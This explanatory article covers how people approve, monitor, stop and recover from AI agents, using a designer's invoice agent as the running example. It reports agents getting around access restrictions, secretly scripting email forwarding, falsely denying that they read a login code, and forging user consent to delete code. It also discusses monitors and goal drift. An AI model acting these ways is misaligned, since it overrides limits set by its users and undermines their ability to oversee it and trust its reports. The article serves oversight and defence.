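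People are also reluctant to prohibit things outright. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When asked, they approved 66.8 percent of the overreach, compared with 40.3 percent among people who were asked to approve every action. Overall, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it suggests that setting most rules to "ask" only postpones the decisions.

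A reversible workspace lets the user or another model judge results instead of predictions. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. It deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, and nobody could tell which from the command alone because a separate file specifies what gets deleted. Their system runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, reports what changed to a separate model, and then keeps or discards the result.

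This works only while the effects stay inside the copy, because restoring an old version of the designer's accounts doesn't recall an email or refund a payment. The approach also requires someone to review the changes before they become permanent. Auto mode leaves that review to the user when it allows edits within a project.

### Where the designer should approve

The designer's page of limits already lets her agent draft reminders and file receipts on its own. For reminders, she should also approve one monthly plan that lists each client, the amount and the due date. Next to each name, the software should quote any promise she has made to that client. A promise like "End of October is fine" is much easier to notice there than in a folder of old messages.

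She should still approve each reminder before it goes out. The request should show the exact text, the recipient and the current balance, with the balance taken from her bank or accounting service, not from the agent's summary. If the agent changes any of these after she approves, the approval should lapse. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took 33 seconds to answer each request in the fullest format. At that rate, a dozen requests a month would take her less than seven minutes.

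Permission prompts should tell users whether they can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. Users could then review reversible actions quickly and save their attention for the rest. Payments, deletions and messages need a different screen from routine requests, so that users can't approve them by repeating the same keystroke.

A larger team can measure how often its reviewers catch bad requests. A manager could tell staff that some requests will be tests, then plant requests with a known fault, such as a wrong amount, in a system that never carries them out. If reviewers caught 45 of 50, their long-run catch rate would plausibly be between about 79 and 96 percent. The tests have to be rare, or people will read more carefully than they do in ordinary work. At one test in every 200 requests, the team would need 10,000 requests to reach 50 tests, so a small office can't measure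 its catch rate reliably. It can still rotate reviewers and have someone else check long runs of approvals, as Yu and colleagues advise.

A refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. When the designer rejects a reminder, the software should block it by every route, including a text message or a note on the next invoice, until she changes her mind.

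## Watching a running system and stopping it

An approval covers only the actions the agent asks about. While the agent is running, someone still has to notice when it goes wrong, stop it and repair what it did.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on how people supervise a working agent. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

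| Measure | Starting figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs without any manual approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% among users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% among users with around 10 sessions | About 9% among experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |

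The last row describes only about one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday may have brought narrower tasks.

### Skilled supervision or declining scrutiny

Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. This is a sensible response to approval fatigue. Anthropic's staff also seem to have done well with less intervention. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

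But the same figures could reflect declining scrutiny. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one. Once she lets actions run without approval, interrupting is her main way to correct it, so she may interrupt more even if she corrects the agent less often. Suppose that in 100 turns a new user refuses an action in 7 and interrupts in another 5, for a total of 12 corrections. An experienced user who refuses nothing and interrupts 9 times in 100 turns corrects the agent less often, even though she interrupts more.

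People also often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude classified the reasons itself, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

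The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. They may have supervised differently from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more human input.

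To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record which turns went wrong. Suppose two users each interrupt 9 turns in 100, and 8 of those interruptions stop a real mistake. If 10 turns went wrong for one user and 30 for the other, the first caught 80 percent of the mistakes and the second only 27 percent. Researchers would also need to record how long after each mistake the user interrupted, because stopping an agent after it has sent an email is much less useful than stopping it before.

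More recently, Cursor reported that its Auto-review mode, in which a classifier checks some of the agent's actions, interrupts the user at least once in about 7 percent of chats. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 9 percent, because here the software interrupts the person. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so new users may skip the period of manual approval in which earlier users could learn what the agent tends to get wrong.

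Agents can help with supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent can only ask about problems it recognises, so it may not ask when it has lost track of the user's goal.

### How a long run departs from its purpose

Suppose the designer writes, "Get my overdue invoices paid, but don't chase the client I gave until the end of October." During a long run, the conversation may outgrow what the model can take in, so the software replaces the older part, including this instruction, with a summary. If the summary reads "The user wants her overdue invoices paid", the agent continues without the exception and has no sign that anything is missing.

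Even a reliable summariser loses limits over time. Assume, with invented figures, that each summary has a 98 percent chance of preserving any given limit. After ten summaries, a single limit has an 82 percent chance of surviving. If the designer set five limits and the losses are independent, the chance that all five survive is:

0.98^(5 × 10) ≈ 0.36

The loss accumulates because each summary is based on the previous one. If the software instead copies her five limits from the original message every time, they will still be intact after ten summaries.

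A subgoal can also replace the goal. To get the invoices paid, the agent may decide to reduce the number marked "overdue" in the accounts. It can do this by extending the due dates, which brings in no money. Each self-generated prompt adds to the problem. Once the agent has written "Next, update the remaining due dates", the next step starts from that instruction, and the designer's request is further back in the conversation.

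Arike and colleagues tested this kind of goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market, then put them in situations that encouraged a competing goal. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added software to structure its work, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the conversation. An agent may therefore keep doing something because its recent history is full of it.

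Those models are now old, and the researchers built the competing goals into the simulation, so the experiment is better evidence of how drift happens than of how often it happens today. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models still remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training a model specifically to remember instructions helped it follow them for longer, although OpenAI gives no figures.

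Another time to check on an agent is after its context is reset. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, so the reset may have had little to do with it.

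### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The easiest way to find out what an agent has done is to ask it, but the answer may be wrong. In September 2026, Business Insider reported that Instinct's agent first denied reading a login code from a user's email and then admitted it. A login code can give access to an account, and a user who believed the denial would have had no reason to secure that account.

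An agent can falsely deny reading an email without intending to deceive. If a summary left out the email, "I didn't read it" may be the most likely continuation. The agent can also admit to something it didn't do when the user presses it, so a later confession isn't proof either. The email service's record of which messages the agent opened would be much better evidence.

Agents sometimes report their own misconduct. In one case OpenAI describes, a model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around a security check. An admission like that is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate, but an investigation shouldn't end just because the agent reports no misconduct.

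The designer can't watch every step, and much of what she would see is routine. She should look first for these signs in the log:

- The agent contacted someone new, spent money, or published or deleted something.
- It opened a mailbox, folder or account that the task didn't need.
- It kept trying after a refusal, or reached the same result by another route.
- It started subagents, created a scheduled task or connected another app.
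- It took far more time, money or turns than similar runs.

She should also read some runs that triggered no alert. If an agent strays in one run out of ten, a random sample of 10 runs has a 65 percent chance of including at least one where it strayed (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 30 runs the chance rises to 96 percent. She can only find the fault if it is visible in the log, so the log has to record what the agent read as well as what it changed.

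Reviewing actions one at a time can miss harm they cause in combination. Reading a client list, writing a file and sending an attachment may each be acceptable, but together they can send the client list to a stranger. A reviewer of the log should therefore ask what the actions were meant to achieve as a whole.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved when some of its staff used it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way past it. On one benchmark task, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on outside access, then submitted the results on GitHub, as the benchmark's public instructions asked.

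OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted this behaviour, so the company paused access to the model. It then made several changes:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
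4. It made it easier for users to inspect a session and see what the monitor had done.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

OpenAI was right to pause the model and test the repair before restoring access, but the evidence that the repair works is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the monitor caught or missed. It also tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had inspired them, which gives little evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure. The "low severity" label also seems to depend partly on luck. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on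 that machine, and it did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

A company's ability to watch its own systems also has limits. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. This episode was separate from the staff's use of the long-running model, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about restored access.

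For a small office, a monitor that can pause a run is more practical than a person who watches all day. But it can raise too many alarms, and OpenAI has been adjusting its own monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If the designer gets into the habit of pressing "continue", a pause will protect her no better than any other permission prompt.

### What the incident counts measure

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tries to count cases in which AI systems evade their users' control. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method and the first results. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included a screenshot or a link to a conversation, and used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm. They then narrowed the results in stages:

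| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users don't intend. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction without hiding it. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, which requires clear evidence but allows a minor incident, a partial record or some doubt about credibility. The case of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

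Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general rise in people posting about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the whole increase. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's later figures, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July, still slightly below the 319 in the month to 12 March. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. The headline assigns all of these to 2026, but the article's text doesn't, and the total may include incidents from late 2025.

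None of these numbers is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions took place. If incidents increase fivefold while sessions increase tenfold, the risk per session falls by half. Agent use was growing during the first count. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

The counts can also miss incidents or include false ones. An incident is counted only if somebody notices it and posts evidence on X, so an agent that quietly reads the wrong folder will probably never be counted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect that searching other sites, such as Reddit, would find more. People can also fake or misread screenshots. The researchers instructed the model to score doubtful cases low, though it can still miss a convincing forgery. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus about as well as two human reviewers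 agreed with each other.

The cause of an incident may also remain unclear. IT之家 lists agents that inserted false user messages to simulate consent. One imitated a user's writing style and made up an order to delete a folder of source code. A model with no hidden goal could produce such a message by confusing its own words with the user's. The incident counts can help find new kinds of failure and decide what to test, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how often a particular agent will fail.

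### Stopping does not undo what happened

Suppose an agent booking a gym class removes another person from the waiting list to make room. It can apologise, but it may be unable to restore that person's place. A stop button doesn't help at that point, and the person who lost the place never had access to one.

Actions like this are probably a small share of what agents do. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But a fast agent can take many actions before anyone stops it. Suppose an orchestrator has four subagents, each of which acts every 5 seconds, and the user needs two minutes to notice a problem and press stop. The subagents will take 96 actions in that time. If each action had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one irreversible action would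 be 54 percent (1 − 0.992⁹⁶).

Stopping a run sooner helps, and so does removing irreversible actions from it. For example, an agent that collects gym times and leaves the booking to the user can't affect anyone else's place on the list.

Stopping an agent between linked steps can cause problems. If the designer interrupts her agent after it has cancelled an old invoice but before it has issued the corrected one, her accounts will be wrong until someone finishes the job. For this kind of work, the stop control should let the agent finish or undo the linked steps it has started before it halts. She also needs an immediate stop for when the next step could do more harm than leaving the work unfinished.

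### Preparing a run

The designer should set a maximum time, cost and number of turns for each run, based on what similar work normally needs. If sorting receipts usually takes 10 minutes, a 20-minute limit leaves room for a difficult month. The limits must also cover subagents. If an orchestrator with a 5-dollar limit can start six subagents with the same limit each, the run can cost 35 dollars. These limits contain runaway work, but they won't stop the system from sending a harmful message in the first minute.

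The software should show the agent her original request and limits again, word for word, at fixed intervals and after every summary or reset. The agent should then write one sentence about how its next step serves that request. If it writes "I am extending due dates to reduce the number of overdue invoices", she can see that it is lowering the overdue count instead of getting the invoices paid. Asking the agent to restate the goal from memory is weaker, because it may repeat a version that has already drifted. Every 20 turns is a reasonable starting point for a long run, and she can adjust the interval if the checks find nothing or come too late.

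The software should keep the log where the agent can't access it. For each action, the log should record the time, tool, account and result, the instruction that led to it, and which agent acted. Without the agent's identity, a user who finds a mistaken email can't tell which subagent sent it or whether that subagent is still working.

Then she should test the stop control before she needs it. She can ask the agent to have a subagent write the time in a test file every minute, and schedule a separate task to do the same in ten minutes. After a few entries, she presses stop and leaves the file alone for half an hour. New entries from the subagent mean the button stopped only the orchestrator. An entry from the scheduled task means she has to cancel schedules separately. She should repeat the test with her laptop closed if the agent runs in the cloud, and again after a major update.

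### When something goes wrong

If the agent is still causing harm, the user should take the quickest action that will prevent more of it. That may be the stop button, or it may be disconnecting the agent's access to email, which also blocks any subagents that use the same connection. Otherwise, this order works for most personal agents:

1. Stop the main run and check that its subagents have stopped too.
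2. Pause scheduled tasks and event triggers, so that the work doesn't start again overnight.
3. Revoke access from the email, bank or accounting service itself, as well as in the agent's settings. If the agent read a password or login code, change the password and end all open sessions.
4. Save the log, the agent's instructions and any generated files. This has to come before a reset, which may delete the evidence along with the agent's memory.
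5. List everything the agent changed or sent, using the records of the services it used.
6. Repair the damage, and tell the people it affected.

The user can usually do some of the repair alone but needs other people for the rest. The designer can restore a deleted receipt from a copy, but only the client can disregard a mistaken reminder, and only the gym can decide whether to put someone back on its list. She should contact those people first, because they may be able to do less if she waits. A client who hears within the hour may not yet have paid the wrong amount.

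The agent can draft an apology or help search the log, but the user should check each of its statements against the services' own records, because an agent that was wrong about what it did may also be wrong about what it has repaired.

Before restarting, she should work out whether the fault came from her instruction, the model, the software or overly broad access. She can then recreate the situation with harmless data, such as an invoice addressed to herself, and run it several times, since a model may behave well once by chance. If these tests go well, she should start a new session from her original wording and allow the agent only to read and draft at first. She can let it send again once she has checked enough drafts to see that it keeps to her limits.
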